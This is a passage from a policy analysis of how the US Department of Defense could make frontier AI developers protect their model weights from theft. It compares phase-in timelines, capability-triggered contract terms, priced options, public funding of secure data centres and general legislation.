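Staff vetting and network separation take months, and sometimes more than a year. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, though newer suppliers say DoD brought them onto classified networks in under three months. The closest comparison for network separation is DoD's move of its own offices to a shared, centrally managed network. MeriTalk reports that DoD moved more than 900 sites in two years and now moves about 40 a month, with roughly 15 networks still to go. A developer has far fewer sites, but a training cluster is harder to move than an office because researchers constantly change their code and can't easily stop work while engineers rebuild the network.

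Secure data centres and new hardware take years. The SL5 Task Force aims for developers to be ready in 2028 or 2029, three to four years after it began work. DoD has allowed itself even longer, four to five years, to replace encryption that future quantum computers could break, although it controls the systems involved and is acting on presidential orders. Its June 2026 strategy calls for new encryption on high-impact systems by 2030 and everywhere else by 2031. In mid-November it had not yet released its implementation plan, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO to Release Implementation Plan for PQC Strategy Soon*.

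### Why a late condition can't undo a theft

A developer can't change or switch off a stolen copy of its weights, and the thieves can make as many copies of it as they like. A government can often recover from other security failures. Engineers can restore a service that an attack takes down, DoD can go back to an earlier version of a model if it notices tampering, and the owner of a stolen password can change it.

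A condition that takes effect after a theft protects only later models and any earlier ones that nobody has taken. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and a condition takes 36 months to apply. By then, the developer will have trained six models under its old security. If an intelligence service copied the second one in month 14, full compliance from month 36 would not undo the theft.

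Rapid progress in AI limits this loss, since a stolen model soon falls behind the newest ones. But the thief can still use every capability the model had when it was stolen. A model that finds software flaws would lose value to the thief mainly as people fixed those flaws, which many organisations are slow to do. The thief could also use the copy to help build its own next model.

An attacker may also already be in the developer's network when the new condition takes effect. US agencies found hackers who had been in one defence company's network for up to a year. If a developer adds a new login system to a network that an intruder already controls, the intruder may get the new passwords. A developer that tightens its security late should therefore search for intruders before it relies on the new controls.

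### How much attackers' tools could improve in 36 months

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. Newer models have exceeded this trend.

CMMC's planned phase-in would have taken 36 months. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would double about 7.7 times in that period, growing to roughly 200 times its starting value. Models that could complete a task that takes an expert one hour at the start of the phase-in could, by the end, complete one that takes an expert 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work.

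The estimated growth depends heavily on the doubling time, and it assumes that the trend continues. If tasks doubled in length every eight months, they would become about 23 times as long over the same period. A 4.7-month doubling time would give growth of more than 30,000-fold over the nearly six years from Congress's order to CMMC's first phase, but that is not a reliable forecast.

This calculation shows how outdated a rule's assumptions could become during a three-year phase-in. If officials chose controls to stop attackers who needed a team of ten, a much smaller team might be able to do the same work before the last contract included those controls. The calculation doesn't show that theft becomes 200 times as likely, or that any given theft would succeed. Task length is only a rough guide to difficulty, and a real thief also faces active defenders, who can use the same models, and has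 to move a very large file without setting off an alarm.

Harper reports that Davies made a similar point about CMMC in September, when she said compliance was only a "point-in-time check" and security had to move at "the pace of the threat". She is right about certificates that last three years. But her remedy so far has been to suspend the outside checks without replacing them, so DoD now has even less evidence about its suppliers between self-assessments.

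### The case for tightening gradually

Officials have good reasons to start with modest requirements and raise them over time. Companies' spending on protection then rises roughly in step with the danger. If DoD had demanded SL5 of every AI supplier in 2025, it would have been requiring chips that did not yet exist, and it would have lost suppliers or received false promises.

Gradual tightening also lets officials learn from mistakes. The first version of CMMC had five levels, and DoD learned from companies' objections that it was too complicated. DoD could hardly have known in 2013 how much trouble its own marking of sensitive documents would cause. According to MeriTalk, Lyndon Lattie told a House subcommittee in November that DoD's task force had concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

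A department also has reason not to scare away its AI suppliers, because it can drop one that refuses reasonable terms only if others remain. This argument is stronger for small manufacturers than for frontier developers. A small company may give up defence work because of a $200,000 assessment. A company with billions of dollars in revenue would barely notice that cost and would be far more worried about a rule that slowed its research.

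### The case against it

Gradual tightening works badly for protection that takes years to build. A government that waits for clear evidence of an attack before ordering a secure data centre will get the building several years after the attack. The evidence may never arrive, because thefts can go undetected, and officials who see none might wrongly conclude that their rules are strict enough.

Requiring too little security can also do more lasting harm than requiring too much. DoD can relax an excessive rule later, as it did with CMMC, and the developer will have wasted some money and time, but no later rule can reverse the loss if a rival state copies the weights. Officials should therefore be willing to pay for some protection before they are sure they need it. This doesn't justify every expensive control, since a developer that falls far behind its rivals would also harm DoD.

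Contract terms also don't bind developers that sell nothing to the government. Suppose five companies have models of similar ability and four of them protect their weights under strict DoD contracts. A rival state's intelligence service that wants such a model will target the fifth company. The four contracts would still make DoD's own model safer from tampering, but the rival state would get much the same capability.

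On balance, gradual tightening makes sense for controls that developers can add in weeks, because mistakes can be corrected quickly and at little expense. Governments should decide on conditions for data centres and hardware years before they have proof that those conditions are needed.

### Stricter levels agreed in advance

DoD could shorten the delay by writing the stricter conditions into the contract at signing and having them take effect when a model reaches a certain ability. For example, a contract could require a separate training network once any of the developer's models can take over a defended test network without help. The developer could then plan for the requirement, and DoD would not have to negotiate it during a crisis.

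Developers have tried something similar in their own policies. Anthropic tied stronger security to more dangerous model abilities, but it replaced that policy in 2026. A company can rewrite its own policy alone but needs DoD's agreement to rewrite a contract.

The timing is difficult because the trigger has to come early enough for the protection to be built before the danger arrives. Suppose DoD wants each protection in place by the time models can do 200-hour cyber tasks, and the length of tasks they can do doubles every 4.7 months. The building times in this table are assumptions chosen to fit the ranges above.

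| Protection | Time to build | Task length that must trigger the work |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter access list and better logs | 1 month | About 170 hours |
| Separate training network | 9 months | About 53 hours |
| Full staff vetting | 18 months | About 14 hours |
| Secure data centre | 36 months | About 1 hour |

Triggers therefore work well for protections that can be put in place quickly. For a data centre, the trigger would have to be a model's ability to do a one-hour task, and models can already do much longer ones. A contract signed today should require work on the data centre to begin without waiting for a trigger.

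The tests must also be hard to avoid. A developer might delay testing a model that it expects to reach the trigger, and the weights of a new model are worth stealing before anyone has tested it. DoD could reduce both problems by requiring tests at fixed points during training and by using outside testers. It could also set a deadline for each protection, regardless of the test results.

### Options with a price

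DoD could instead buy the right to order protection later at a fixed price. In an invented example, DoD pays a developer $4 million at signing to design an isolated training network, and the developer agrees to build it for $25 million if DoD orders it within two years. With the design finished, construction takes six months. Without the option, the two sides might need three months to negotiate and the developer nine months to design and build, so the option cuts the delay from twelve months to six.

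If DoD never orders the network, it loses $4 million but keeps the design, which it might use elsewhere if the contract allows. The developer gets paid for preparing, so it has less reason to resist. DoD also settles the price while it can still choose another supplier.

However, an option covers only what the two sides described in advance. If attackers find a way around the isolated network in the second year, DoD's option to buy it will not provide the protection DoD needs. DoD would also need to find $25 million quickly. Options therefore suit protections that will be useful against many kinds of attack, such as a separate network or a limit on outgoing data. Specific software products are less suitable because they may soon be out of date.

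### Government money

The government could also pay directly for the protection that takes longest to put in place, and start before any contract requires it. Sella Nevo, for example, has proposed government-owned secure data centres, starting with small pilot sites. Because the money would not come from a particular AI contract, the government could offer the sites even to developers that sell it nothing.

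A developer has little reason to pay for protecting the public's interests as well as its own. It is fair to object to giving public money to some of the world's richest companies for security they arguably owe their customers anyway, so the government could ask developers to pay what the protection is worth to them commercially and cover the rest itself.

Public funding doesn't guarantee that secure training sites would open quickly, because the government would still have to design and build them. AI hardware might change before they opened, and developers might leave a site empty if its rules made research too slow. A small pilot would reveal these problems at a fraction of the cost. It would also give DoD direct evidence, which it now lacks, of how much a secure training site slows a developer down.

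### General regulation

Congress could require every frontier developer in the United States to protect its weights, whether or not it sells to the government. Such a law is the only one of the four remedies that would bind the fifth company in the earlier example, and it would not require contracting officers to reopen any agreements.

But a law could take as long to write as CMMC did. Congress would have to agree on it, and then an agency would probably have to write detailed rules and hire inspectors. The president's June order on AI ruled out mandatory licensing, which suggests that the White House would resist strict controls. A general law would also have to suit every developer it covered, so its requirements might be weaker than those DoD could get from one supplier. It would not apply to developers abroad, and it could not speed up the construction of data centres.

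Congress could avoid some of the delay by putting the quickest protections in the law itself. It could limit who may copy the weights of the most capable models and require developers to log every transfer and report thefts within 72 hours. Developers could comply within weeks of the law taking effect, without waiting for an agency to finish a longer list of requirements. DoD could still demand more in its own contracts.
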